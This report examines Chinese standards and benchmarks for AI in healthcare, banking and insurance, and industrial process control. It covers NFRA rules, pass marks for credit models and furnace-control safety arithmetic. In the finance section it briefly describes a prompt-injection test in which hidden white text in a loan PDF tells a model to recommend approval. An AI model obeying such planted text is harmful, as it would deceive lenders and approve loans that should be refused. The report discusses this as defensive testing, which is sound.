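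That is a poor result on safety, but many of the questions concern consent, privacy or fairness and are graded by agreement with a reference answer, so the score does not mean that Qwen gives wrong medical answers more than half the time. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to help build the dataset and then tested a DeepSeek model on it, which could have favoured that model. The improvement after training is also partly due to the training questions being similar to the test questions.

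Future Doctor, a Chinese healthcare AI company with a commercial interest in the results, built a third benchmark, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), with 32 clinical experts. BriefGlance's *New Medical AI Benchmark Puts Clinical Safety Before Raw Power* (2026) reports that CSEDB has 2,069 open-ended questions in 26 specialties. Of its 30 measures, 17 concern safety, such as recognising urgent symptoms and giving correct doses, and 13 concern effectiveness. Software scores the answers, and clinicians verify the scores.

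Across six models, performance fell by 13.3% in high-risk situations. Future Doctor's own MedGPT scored highest overall and on both safety and effectiveness, ahead of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking is a problem even if the company did not cheat, because its staff helped decide what a good answer looks like and probably had similar ideas when they trained MedGPT. The drop in high-risk situations is more credible than the ranking, since the company had less to gain from it.

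The groups that write the tests overlap elsewhere too. Jie Xu is the corresponding author of both the MedBench study and the paper on the 12,000 questions, and leads the working group for the Shanghai standard. Mouxiao Bian is one of that standard's main drafters. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people in China have this expertise, but agreement between these tests is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

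All the models in these studies are now at least a generation old, so the results are more useful for judging the tests than for judging the models hospitals use today.

### Whether the scores predict what happens to patients

All three benchmarks measure answers to questions, not what happens to patients. A patient may misunderstand a good answer or a doctor may ignore it, and a nurse may notice a mistake in a poor one before it causes harm. The questions also usually contain the relevant facts, while a real patient might forget to mention a blood thinner unless the chatbot asks.

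The test designers accept part of this criticism. The MedBench study acknowledges that the benchmark tests only text and may not capture the "noise and ambiguity" of real clinics. Future Doctor responded by writing longer, open-ended questions that resemble clinical cases, and the Beijing centre uses real patient records. These changes make the questions more realistic, but they do not show that higher-scoring models lead to fewer missed diagnoses.

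Bian and colleagues go further, suggesting that before a hospital adopts a model, it could run a week's worth of clinical questions through it in a closed test environment and look for dangerous answers. After adoption, the hospital could regularly check random samples of the model's conversations and give doctors an easy way to report errors. They write that none of the institutions they studied had a comparable set of test questions, but they do not say how many they studied.

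Hospitals and local governments publish their own encouraging figures, but these are hard to interpret. In October 2026, a national pilot base in Guangdong announced that it had assembled 84 specialised medical models. In *国家人工智能应用中试基地（医疗领域）形成84个垂类模型矩阵*, Cai (蔡) (2026) reports a success rate above 96% for an agent that answers vaccination questions and a diagnostic accuracy above 95% for one that treats skin diseases with traditional medicine. Cai does not explain who judged the answers or how many cases they examined. If most of the dermatology patients had the same common condition, 95% accuracy might not be impressive.

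The Shanghai draft contains the beginnings of a better test. It compares a measure of a service's results before and after a hospital adopts a model:

improvement = (result after − result before) / result before

The hospital chooses the measure, so it could use the share of strokes its doctors recognise on the first visit or the number of patients seen per hour. Even with a good measure, other changes in the same period, such as new staff, could explain any difference.

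Comparing places would be more convincing. The NHC's decision support has reached some counties before others, so researchers could compare missed diagnoses, emergency admissions or deaths in counties that had it with those in similar counties that did not yet have it. Provincial regulators already have some of the necessary data for online care, because the 2022 rules entitle them to collect medical records, prescriptions, complaints and adverse event reports. The rules do not list whether a consultation involved AI among the data to be collected.

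## Rules and tests for AI in banks and insurers

China's financial regulators leave most of the testing of AI to the banks and insurers that use it, and hold them responsible for the results. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) set out this approach on June 18, 2026, in its *Guiding Opinions* on how banks and insurers should develop and use AI safely. The document's 32 points range from the duties of a bank's board to the supply of computing power.

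The Asian Banker, in *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate*, describes the Opinions as the NFRA's first framework devoted to AI. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, who published the text with an English translation, thinks they add nothing new and mainly coordinate existing policy. Many of the principles are familiar, but some points are specific, such as a list of personal details that banks may not use to train a generative model.

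The Opinions apply to all banks, including foreign-owned ones, and to insurers, wealth management companies and financial holding companies. The Opinions rank below binding measures and set no fines. However, these institutions still have good reason to comply, because the NFRA licenses and inspects them, and under point 27 its local offices must correct poor implementation and punish violations.

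Their main principle is that whoever uses AI is responsible for it. If a supplier's model recommends loans that borrowers cannot repay, the bank has to answer to the NFRA. The board must put a committee in charge of AI and keep its use within the bank's ability to manage risk. In Legal Daily's *32项指导意见规范金融领域人工智能健康发展* (2026), an NFRA official says that institutions should stop adopting AI just because it is new.

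### Which applications are high-risk

Under point 15, each institution keeps an inventory of its AI applications and grades their risk. It considers how important the business is, how widely it uses the application, how much the application affects customers, how heavily the work depends on the model and how complex the model is.

Point 16 removes this discretion for some generative AI applications. An application is automatically high-risk if it involves financial transactions, asset valuation, credit approval, insurance underwriting, claims or risk management, or if it directly concerns customers' interests and directly affects whether they enter a financial contract. The institution's risk management committee must approve a high-risk application before anyone uses it.

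| Application | Probable status under point 16 |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions | High-risk |
| Conventional statistical model that scores borrowers | Not automatically high-risk, but the bank may grade it so |
| Language model that copies figures from insurance claim forms | Probably high-risk, because it involves claims |
| Chatbot that explains savings products | Unclear |
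| Language model that drafts internal notices | Not automatically high-risk |

The second row depends on how one reads a long Chinese sentence. Backer's translation applies "generative" only to the applications that affect customers and contracts, which would make every AI model used in credit approval high-risk. In the Chinese text, "generative AI applications" comes at the end of the sentence and seems to apply to the whole list, so only generative models used in credit approval would be high-risk. This narrower reading makes some sense because banks have used statistical scoring for decades and understand it better, though a bad scoring model can refuse just as many good borrowers as a bad language model.

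*全球金融大模型应用、存在问题及对中国的借鉴* (Chen Guowang, 2026) describes an AI customer service agent that wrongly promised a guaranteed return on a deposit. Regulators summoned the institution, which paid customers the difference. Chen, who heads a banking research institute at the financial news site JRJ, nevertheless lists customer service among the low-risk uses that regulators should treat leniently. His example suggests that customer service can need stricter treatment, since customers may well have made deposits because of what the agent told them.

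### When a person must decide

Regulators worry most about opaque models in credit decisions. Sheila Bair, who sits on the NFRA's International Advisory Council, named a lack of transparency and algorithmic bias in lending as emerging risks, according to China Daily's *Finance sector AI oversight encouraged* (2026). She urged institutions to be cautious until regulators understand the risks better.

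Under Point 22, if a bank cannot explain a model's output well enough, it may use the model in high-risk work only as an aid, and a person must make the final decision. Banks must also have a person review key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a substantial financial effect, however easy the model is to explain.

The Opinions do not define how good an explanation has to be. Banks write their own standards for high-risk applications, so a bank that wants to automate more decisions has a reason to set a low standard. It is also unclear whether a reviewer must look at every case. A lender that approves small loans online in seconds could no longer do so if a person had to check each one, but if reviewers checked only one in 100, no person would read most of the loan applications.

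Reviewers may miss many mistakes even if they see every case. Chen writes that frontline staff commonly rely too much on AI output and check it too little. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong recommendation on 50 of 1,000 loan applications. Officers who catch 40 of these errors leave ten bad decisions, but officers who have got used to agreeing with the assistant might catch only ten and leave 40. The Opinions require the review but do not require banks to measure how often reviewers catch errors. A bank could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue.

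### Outside models and customers' data

Point 5 requires any generative model that a bank brings in from outside to have a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This extends the filing regime to models that only bank employees use, which it would not otherwise cover. Chen reports that Morgan Stanley gave about 16,000 financial advisers an assistant based on GPT-4. A Chinese bank, or a foreign bank's Chinese subsidiary, could do the same only with a model that had a CAC filing.

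The rule is harder to apply to open models. A bank might download a version of a model from a developer that has filed a public chatbot, then retrain it on the bank's own documents. The Opinions do not specify whether the developer's filing covers that version. The bank is probably safest choosing a developer and model on the CAC's list and recording the exact version.

Point 18 requires banks to assess outside models themselves, including their weaknesses and suitability for the task, because a filing is weak evidence that a model is good at banking. Banks must also keep a list of accepted partners and state in their contracts who is responsible for security.

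Point 24 bars institutions from using names, identity card numbers, mobile phone numbers, bank card numbers and similar personal information to train or optimise generative models. A language model can reproduce passages from its training data, so one customer's details could appear in an answer to another. The ban does not cover everyday use, so a loan assistant may read the name on an application, but the bank may not later use an application that contains the name to improve the assistant.

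What else counts as "similar" information is debatable. Chen includes credit records, in which case a bank would have to anonymise real credit histories thoroughly before training a language model on them. This is difficult when a history contains unusual dates and amounts. The NFRA's data security rules of December 2024, *银行保险机构数据安全管理办法*, already require institutions to sort data into core, important and general levels, and to separate sensitive data from the rest of the general level.

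A model can still be biased after names are removed from its training data. If a bank's past officers refused too many applicants from one county, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same from addresses alone. Point 23 requires banks to review their data, assess the effect on particular groups, justify any use of protected characteristics and delete biased samples. It does not specify which characteristics are protected or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

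### Tests and reports to the regulator

Under Point 4, institutions should build their own sets of test questions and measures covering a model's basic abilities, its usefulness in financial work, and its safety and reliability. Point 20 adds stress tests and checks for adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. Banks must assess how sensitive and stable the model is and how well it handles noisy data and faults, and must keep monitoring its performance after launch.

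For a loan assistant, a stress test might replace this year's sales figures with those from a recession. An adversarial test might hide white text in an applicant's PDF with the instruction to recommend approval. This is a form of prompt injection, which point 25 lists along with threats to AI agents, such as corrupted memory and misuse of tools.

None of the 32 points gives a numerical pass mark, so one bank could accept a model if the hidden text manipulates it in 1% of attempts, and another could accept 10%. In point 28, the NFRA promises to work with other departments on a technical framework for generative AI, with clearer standards for safe development, but gives no date. The State Council's report on financial work, *国务院关于金融工作情况的报告* (2026), presented to the legislature on November 3, refers only in general terms to exploring AI in finance and preventing model risks.

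Under point 29, institutions must report to the NFRA or its local office if they use generative AI in services to the public or in high-risk applications. The point sets no deadline and does not list what the report must contain. It also does not require institutions to wait for an answer, so the reporting requirement is much weaker than medical device registration.

The value of these reports depends on whether officials can judge them. China Daily reports that in a World Bank survey of 27 financial authorities in emerging and developing economies, nearly half said they lacked adequate systems, resources and processes to monitor AI and its effects. The survey does not measure the NFRA's ability, but point 31 commits the agency to training staff so that their skills match the complexity of the technology.

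### A loan-approval assistant from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a city bank wants a language model to help with loans to small businesses. The model would read each applicant's accounts, tax records and bank statements, estimate the risk of default and recommend a decision. It is high-risk from the start because it involves credit approval.

| Step | Who decides | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
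| Proposal | The lead department, under the board's AI committee | Purpose, limits and risk grade, in the AI inventory |
| Choice of model | The bank, from models with a CAC filing | Assessment of the model, supplier contract, version |
| Training | The bank's data and ethics reviewers | Data sources, removal of personal details, checks for bias |
| Testing | The bank's testers | Test cases, results, weaknesses |
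| Approval | The risk management committee | Its decision and any conditions |
| Report | No outside approval | Report to the NFRA or its local office |
| Each loan | A credit officer | Original data, reasoning path, any thresholds that were triggered, the decision |
| Monitoring | The bank | Performance, changes to the model, audits |
| Withdrawal | The bank, under conditions it set beforehand | Reason, date, move to the backup process |

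The Opinions specify the decision-maker at only some of these steps, most clearly the risk management committee. The bank has to specify the others in its own rules, and would be wise to keep the people who test the model separate from those who want to launch it.

Suppose a restaurant owner applies for a loan of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The bank's AI assistant recommends refusal because sales fell by 30% in March, more than the bank's warning threshold of 25%. The credit officer phones the owner, learns that the restaurant had closed for repairs, and approves the loan. The bank keeps the owner's documents, the assistant's reasoning, a note that sales crossed the threshold, and the officer's decision. It must keep the logs for at least as long as the business they cover lasts, which presumably means five years for a five-year loan.

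The record of the "reasoning path" may be of limited use, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what produced its recommendation. If the assistant had marked the restaurant down because of its address, its written reasoning might still include only the sales figures. The bank could test for this by changing only the address and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

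If the bank shows customers AI-generated text, it must label the text and tell them about it. The Opinions do not require the bank to give reasons to an applicant it refuses, but the Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, and a right to reject decisions made solely by automated means.

Monitoring a lending model is slow because borrowers can take months or years to default. By the time losses show that the model's standards were too loose, the bank may have made thousands of loans based on its recommendations. The bank can watch for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a change in how often officers reject the recommendations. It will learn much less about good applicants it wrongly refused, since it never sees whether they would have repaid.

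Point 17 requires the bank to decide in advance when it will stop the assistant in an emergency or withdraw it for good. The bank must also have a backup system or a manual process ready. If it has dismissed most of its credit officers by then, it may have too few staff to carry out the manual process.

### The central bank's pass marks

An older standard, JR/T 0221-2021, *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范*, does contain numbers. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued it in March 2021, about 20 months before the release of ChatGPT. It is a recommended standard for financial institutions, suppliers of algorithms and outside evaluators. Its drafters include the largest state-owned banks, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent Cloud.

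The standard covers safety, explainability, accuracy and speed, and makes safety a precondition for using an algorithm. It sets stricter limits for uses that involve money than for other uses.

| Test | Measure | Limit if money is involved | Limit otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases into two groups | AUC | At least 0.75 | At least 0.65 |
| Sorting cases into several groups | Average F1 | At least 0.20 | At least 0.15 |
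| Predicting a number | Relative standard deviation | At most 0.1 | At most 0.2 |
| 10% physical adversarial samples | Change in accuracy | At most 0.05 | At most 0.07 |
| 10% imitation samples | Change in accuracy | At most 0.07 | At most 0.09 |

The most important measure for lending is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The standard calculates it by ranking all borrowers from the lowest score to the highest:

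AUC = (sum of the defaulters' ranks − *M*(*M* + 1)/2) / (*M* × *N*)

Here *M* is the number of borrowers who defaulted and *N* the number who repaid. Suppose a bank tests a model on five past borrowers, and the two who defaulted rank third and fifth. Their ranks add up to 8, so the AUC is (8 − 3)/(2 × 3), or about 0.83. This means the model ranked the defaulter above the repayer in five of the six possible pairs.

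At the pass mark of 0.75, a model ranks one pair of borrowers in four in the wrong order. Such a model may still be useful in lending, where much depends on events that nobody can foresee. But the AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a model halved every borrower's true chance of default, its AUC would stay the same, but a bank that relied on it would charge too little interest on all its loans.

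The precision of the result also depends on the number of defaults in the test, for which the standard sets no minimum. If a test with 50 defaulters and 950 repayers measures an AUC of 0.75, a common approximation puts the margin of error at about 0.08, so the model's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.83. The test also covers only people who received loans, so it shows little about the kinds of applicant the bank used to refuse.

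Some of the other limits are lenient. A model that guessed at random among five equally common groups would score an average F1 of about 0.20 and pass, even where money is involved. The limit for predicted numbers is hard to apply because it is set on the relative standard deviation, and the appendix gives formulas for two other measures of error but not for that one.

The attack tests have similar problems. Physical adversarial samples are real objects made to fool a model, such as patterned glasses that confuse face recognition. If a system is normally right 90% of the time and these samples make up 10% of the test, the standard allows its overall accuracy to fall to 85%. A system that got 60% of the attack samples wrong would still reach that level (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85). A bank could therefore meet the standard while verifying customers with a face recognition system that most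 such attacks would defeat.

For digital attacks, the developer chooses the success rate it can tolerate, and experts judge whether that rate suits the business. The highest success rate in testing must be within 0.1 of the chosen rate. Taken literally, this rule fails a model that does much better than planned. If the developer tolerates a 30% success rate and attackers succeed only 5% of the time, the difference is 0.25. The drafters presumably meant to limit only how far the tested rate could exceed the chosen one.

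The rules on explanation are more demanding. A bank that uses deep learning must justify using such a complex method. Where money is involved, it must also apply at least three of six techniques for explaining the results. One of these, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the inputs. For example, it might attribute four percentage points of a borrower's estimated risk to late payments and three to existing debt. This works well for a model with 30 numerical inputs. But a language model that reads 40 pages of accounts has thousands of words as inputs, and a credit officer would learn very little from seeing a prediction divided among them.

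The loan assistant can take the AUC test if it produces a risk score. For outputs that the accuracy measures do not fit, such as a written credit report, the standard allows a test in which the new model must beat a baseline. The difficulty of that test depends entirely on the baseline. The standard also includes several requirements that the NFRA later introduced, including a review committee, monitoring after launch and a withdrawal procedure. It goes further than the NFRA by requiring a mechanism to compensate users for losses caused by violations or poor management.

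### A guide for comparing language models

Financial associations in Sichuan and Chongqing published a guide to evaluating large language models in finance, *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南*, on December 25, 2025. It is a voluntary group standard for institutions in the region that are choosing between models. Most of the drafters are banks, which buy AI, and the online lender Sichuan XW Bank led them. By contrast, a medical AI supplier led the drafting of the standard for health-consultation agents.

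The guide divides a model's abilities into 13 areas with 53 test items. For each item, it gives the test steps, sample questions and a measure.

| Type of measure | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 34 | Does the model separate facts from opinions? |
| Accuracy | 13 | Does it extract the right figures from a financial report? |
| Speed and computing needs | 4 | How long does it take to start answering? |
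| Refusal rate | 1 | Does it refuse to explain how to manipulate a share price? |
| Variation in numerical answers | 1 | Does it calculate the same ratio each time? |

For accuracy, the guide refers to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), the national standard on testing large models. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The guide has no matching test for how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions, so a bank should add one.

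The test of numerical stability is one of the most useful for a loan assistant. Testers ask the model to make the same calculation at least 20 times, such as working out a company's debt as a share of its assets. They then calculate the coefficient of variation, normally defined as:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

If a model answers "60%" nineteen times and "6%" once, because it misplaced a decimal point, the coefficient is about 0.21. If it gives the wrong answer, "6%", every time, the coefficient is zero. Stability is therefore worth measuring only alongside accuracy, and the guide has items for both.

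Some of the guide's fairness tests would also suit the loan assistant. In one, the model assesses two customers with identical finances but different ages or home regions. Another group of questions tests whether the model invents facts about institutions that do not exist. The guide recommends running the whole evaluation five to ten times, since a model may do well once by luck.

Its grading method is less convincing. Most items are scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with no description of what earns a 3 or a 4, so graders at two banks could easily give the same answer different marks. Testers may also use AI models as judges, but must write instructions to stop them from making things up. Some items would be of little help to a credit officer, such as those that measure how varied a model's sentences are or how well it compares monetary policy to a reservoir.

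Banks choose the items that suit their purpose, and the guide does not set weights or pass marks. For a loan assistant, it would make sense to require high scores on numbers, facts, privacy and fairness, and to reject any model that fails one of these, even if it writes well.

A fintech alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun district issued *大模型金融领域可信应用参考框架* (2025), a framework for trustworthy use of large models in finance, three weeks before the Sichuan and Chongqing guide. Two Shanghai associations have published another evaluation guide. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, in *The group standard "Guidelines for Evaluating the Application of Large Financial Models"* (2026), calls it the first group standard in the country to focus on financial business abilities. Without a single set of tests, a supplier can choose the one on which its model scores best. Chen would prefer one set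 for the whole industry, with outside assessors and minimum standards for safety, accuracy, compliance and fairness.

### What banks report about their own systems

The Sichuan and Chongqing guide contains no scores for named models. Banks and insurers publish results, and Chen collects several of them, but the models cannot be compared because the results come from different tasks.

| Institution | Use | Reported result |
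|---|---|---|
| China Construction Bank | Risk control for 98% of retail lending | Credit card fraud loss rate down 52% in a year |
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) | Detecting face swaps and other forgeries | Recognition rate raised to 70% |
| China Pacific Insurance | Processing claims | Team efficiency up by more than 30%, case quality score up by 25% |

The fall in fraud losses matters most to customers and shareholders, but it does not show how much the AI contributed. The bank might also have tightened its card limits, or criminals might have moved to other targets. Comparing the results with those for similar accounts that the system did not cover would be more informative, though this is difficult once the system covers nearly everyone.

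ICBC's figure means about three in ten forgeries get past the system. Whether that is acceptable depends on what other checks the bank makes and how many genuine customers the system rejects. If 10,000 people verify their faces and ten of them are impostors, the system would catch about seven. If it also wrongly rejected 1% of genuine customers, it would stop about 100 of them.

Chen argues that large models cannot yet meet the 99.99% stability that financial work demands, especially in complex calculations and long chains of reasoning. That standard is reasonable for transferring money, where one error in 10,000 is serious. No lender predicts defaults nearly that accurately, with or without AI. A bank should therefore use ordinary software for the loan assistant's arithmetic and judge the model's recommendations against those of its own credit officers.

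### What applies to securities firms

The Opinions do not cover securities firms, which answer to the China Securities Regulatory Commission. If a bank and a brokerage used the same language model to recommend investments, only the bank would need approval from its risk management committee under point 16 and have to report to the NFRA. The brokerage would still have to follow the CAC's rules if it offered the model to the public. It could also test the model against JR/T 0221-2021, which applies to financial institutions in general.

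The asset management rules that four financial regulators issued jointly in April 2018 cover some uses of AI. Firms need an investment adviser's licence to give investment advice with AI, and those that manage assets with AI must report the model's main parameters and the logic of its allocations to their regulator. The regulators wrote these rules for automated portfolio services, and a language model with billions of parameters has no short list of main parameters to report.

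On July 3, 2026, the central bank, the NFRA, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange regulator published draft cybersecurity measures that would apply to all financial institutions (Zheng Ting, Ying Eryin, Liang Xiao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, *筑安于数*, 2026). A week later, the NFRA published a more detailed draft for banks, insurers and financial holding companies. It covers supply chains, outsourcing and the security of new technology (Mok, *Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity in the Banking and Insurance Industries*, 2026). The comment periods for both drafts closed in August.

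## Standards and safety tests for industrial models

In a factory, a model's output may go straight to a machine, whereas a credit officer can reject a model's bad recommendation before any money leaves the bank.

| Use | What the model produces | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A judgment on whether a photographed part has a defect | Let a cracked part reach a customer |
| Scheduling | An order of jobs for each machine | Leave machines idle or delay deliveries |
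| Maintenance advice | A warning that a bearing will soon fail | Cause a needless stoppage or a breakdown |
| Process control | A temperature, speed or valve setting | Damage equipment, start a fire or injure someone |

Process control differs from other industrial uses because the model's output takes effect without anyone having to act on it. If the model opens a gas valve too far, the excess gas is already flowing by the time anyone notices. Errors can also compound, because each setting changes the temperature the model reads next, and a test made up of separate questions cannot show this.

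Industrial models are also not subject to most of the rules that apply to medicine and finance. A factory's internal model generally needs no CAC filing, and China appears to have no equivalent of medical device registration for industrial AI. GB/T 45654-2025 lists automatic control among the settings that need extra protection, but a company that does not file has little reason to test against the standard.

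### What the "AI plus manufacturing" opinions ask for

MIIT, the CAC and six other agencies set out national policy in the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which mainly promotes adoption. By 2027, the agencies want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. They also want 1,000 advanced industrial agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and 500 typical applications in wide use. The document sets no numerical target for safety, such as a maximum error rate or a share of models that must pass a test.

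Some of the safety language is about using AI to make factories safer, for example by warning of accidents or spotting dangerous behaviour in food plants. The most specific advice on the safety of the AI itself is in an appendix for companies.

| Stage | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Setting targets | Measure missed warnings and false alarms in production |
| Choosing a model | Consider its origin, known flaws and protection against attack |
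| Before full use | Try the model in a real production environment |
| During use | Test regularly for invented answers, accuracy and robustness, and filter inputs and outputs |
| Protecting the network | Grade the network's security, register the details, undergo compliance checks and fix problems |

The last row has the strongest legal backing because it rests on the Cybersecurity Law and MIIT's measures on industrial internet security. The agencies only "encourage" companies to test for invented answers and robustness. Each company decides how often to test, what to ask and how many errors to accept.

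The advice to measure missed warnings is still valuable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steel plates have cracks. A model that passes every plate is right 98% of the time but misses every crack, and a company that looked only at accuracy might buy it.

A trial in real production is also sensible, but trialing a process-control model can itself be dangerous. The opinions do not tell companies to first run such a model alongside human operators without letting it change anything. They do advise companies to start with business management and product design and then extend AI to production in stages, which would leave the most dangerous uses until later.

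Other parts of the opinions encourage direct control by AI. The agencies want steel companies to develop models that adjust production in real time, and electronics companies to use AI for adjustments within milliseconds. No person could approve adjustments that fast, so it would be impossible to require a human decision, the NFRA's main safeguard for banks. The agencies promise to work on standards for grading, evaluation and emergency response in industry, but give no date.

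### The GB/T 45288 series

GB/T 45288 is a series of recommended national standards for large models in general, and its first three parts took effect in February 2025. Part 1, the China National Standardization Administration's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a common architecture and sets general requirements. Part 2 contains the tests, and Part 3 grades the maturity of a company's large-model services. Further parts on vision, multimodal, coding and speech models were in preparation in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

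According to Part 1, a large model generally has at least 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The "AI plus manufacturing" opinions also encourage small models for narrow industrial tasks, so the series might not cover a small model that controls a dangerous machine, despite the risk.

Part 2, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation, covers text, images, audio and video. For each ability, testers use at least 200 items, run the test three times and average the results. Some tests would suit a factory, such as finding small objects in a photo, reading trends from a chart or noticing a fire in a video. For detection of abnormal behaviour, testers also measure response time and false alarms. But no task involves choosing machine settings from sensor readings, and the sound recognition examples include traffic, birdsong and doorbells but not a failing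 motor.

Averaging scores over three runs can hide inconsistent answers, the kind of unreliability that matters most in a factory. If the right furnace temperature is 1,200°C and a model proposes 1,200°C twice and 1,500°C once, it scores 67%, the same as a model that always gets the same two-thirds of its questions right. Engineers could find out which questions the second model gets wrong and avoid using it for them, but they could not do this with the first model because its answer to the same question changes between runs.

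For tasks without a single right answer, human graders score answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including truthfulness and consistency when the tester repeats a question. They also grade harmfulness, defined as bias, violence, illegal content and violations of socialist core values. An answer recommending a furnace setting that would crack the lining would therefore probably lose marks for truthfulness but not for harmfulness. Part 2 does not set a minimum score for passing.

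### Standards for industrial and steel models

In July 2025, 15 technical committees were drafting three guidance documents on industrial foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many factory tasks. The documents cover the models' architecture, their technical requirements and the agents built on them. At a meeting on the drafts, experts said that industrial uses require high precision and reliability, quick responses on site and long-term memory, and that existing models could not yet link many production processes. SESEC reports that participants also asked for changes to the drafts' titles, key definitions and scope. The committees planned to publish all three in early 2026 as GB/Z documents, which are non-binding.

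SC42, the national AI subcommittee, also planned standards for large models in steel, power and other sectors, with test data for each industry. On October 13, 2026, developers released version 4.0 of Qiusuo (求索), which tests AI against national standards. 新京报's *“求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026) reports that it covers everything from chips to industry applications and safety governance, with supporting material for fields including power, medicine and steel, so a benchmark for steel may now exist.

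A test's value for process control depends on its tasks. Asking a model why a steel plate cracked tests its knowledge of steelmaking, but testing it as a controller requires a real or simulated production line that responds to the settings it chooses.

MIIT's AI standards committee could write such a test. MIIT's plan for setting up the committee makes it responsible for both industry-specific models and safety governance, and places its secretariat at CAICT. At the end of 2025, 52 of the committee's standards were awaiting the ministry's approval.

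The committee's work on robots comes closest to testing AI that moves machines. The committee has finished a benchmark standard for embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. CAICT used the standard for a first round of tests, which six companies completed. SESEC reports that the round covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of what it calls "ontology", probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for a robot's body. To show that a robot is safe, and not just capable of a task such as sorting parts, testers would also have to measure how reliably it stops when a worker steps in front of it.

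### MIIT's safety benchmark

On July 13, 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for large models. According to Richard Chen's article for the South China Morning Post, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), the centre considers existing frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems and wants a standard testing platform to help industry comply with the rules.

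The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a model large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. The aim is to limit invented answers, data leaks and jailbreaks (deceptive prompts that get a model to break its rules).

The benchmark lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654-2025, so the centre is probably building on that standard. If so, most of the risks will concern what a model writes, despite the word "industrial" in the centre's name. The work on robustness could be more useful to factories, especially if testers include faulty sensor readings among the malformed inputs. The centre says it designed the benchmark around safety needs in real applications, according to Securities Times's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026). The centre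 does not seem to have released any results or test questions since July.

| Document or benchmark | Latest known stage | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45288, Part 2 | In force since February 2025 | Capability, with some checks of consistency and harmful content |
| GB/T 45288, Part 3 | In force since February 2025 | The maturity of a provider's services |
| Guidance on industrial foundation models | Drafts in July 2025 | Probably nothing directly, since it covers architecture and requirements |
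| Steel model standards | Planned in July 2025 | Not yet clear |
| MIIT committee's robot benchmark | Awaiting publication in December 2025 | Probably capability |
| Qiusuo 4.0 | Released in October 2026 | Capability and safety governance |
| MIIT centre's safety benchmark | Under construction since July 2026 | Safety of content and reliability of answers |

### A model that proposes furnace settings

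Suppose a steel mill heats slabs to about 1,200°C in a gas-fired furnace before rolling them. Every ten minutes, a model reads the temperatures and the production schedule, then proposes new gas and air flows that should save fuel. Too little air leaves unburned gas, which can explode.

Several existing rules apply whether or not the mill uses AI.

| Rule | What it means for the furnace |
|---|---|
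| GB 6222, on gas safety in industry | The gas and air pipes need low-pressure alarms |
| GB/T 20438, on functional safety | The automatic gas shut-off needs a defined level of reliability |
| GB/T 22239, on network security | The control system needs extra protection against attackers |
| MIIT's measures on industrial internet security | The mill grades its own network security and registers the details |

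Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. GB/T 20438, the Chinese edition of the international standard IEC 61508, divides it into four levels. At level 2, a shut-off system that rarely has to act may fail in 0.1% to 1% of the cases where it is needed. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults in software at level 2 or above. An engineer would therefore normally keep the model out of the shut-off system and let the shut-off system override the model.

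This protects the furnace from a single bad setting, but a model that makes many mistakes can still undermine it. A proposal every ten minutes adds up to 52,560 a year. If the mill applies them automatically and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the shut-off has to act about five times a year. The accident rate is then:

accidents per year = dangerous settings per year × chance that the shut-off fails

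| | Dangerous settings | Chance of failure | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' original assumption | One in ten years | 1 in 100 | One in 1,000 years |
| With the model | About 5.3 a year | 1 in 100 | One in 19 years |

A model that is safe 99.99% of the time could make an accident about 50 times as likely, even though the shut-off works as well as before. The mill would have to redo its safety assessment in any case, because GB/T 20438 uses a different measure, dangerous failures per hour, for protection that has to act more than once a year.

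Ordinary software could block many of the dangerous proposals by enforcing fixed limits. The limits must cover combinations of settings as well as individual ones. A high gas flow and a low air flow may each be acceptable, but together they could fill the furnace with unburned gas.

The mill could also have an operator approve each of the model's 144 daily proposals, but operators may come to trust the model too much, as bank staff often do. Even so, the model's role should affect how strictly the mill tests it. *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究* (Wei Guanghui, Chen Yujie and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing a large model's risk partly by its role in a business process and how it interacts with that process, and tries the method on a model for the power industry. By this method, the furnace model would presumably count as riskier if it set the valves itself.

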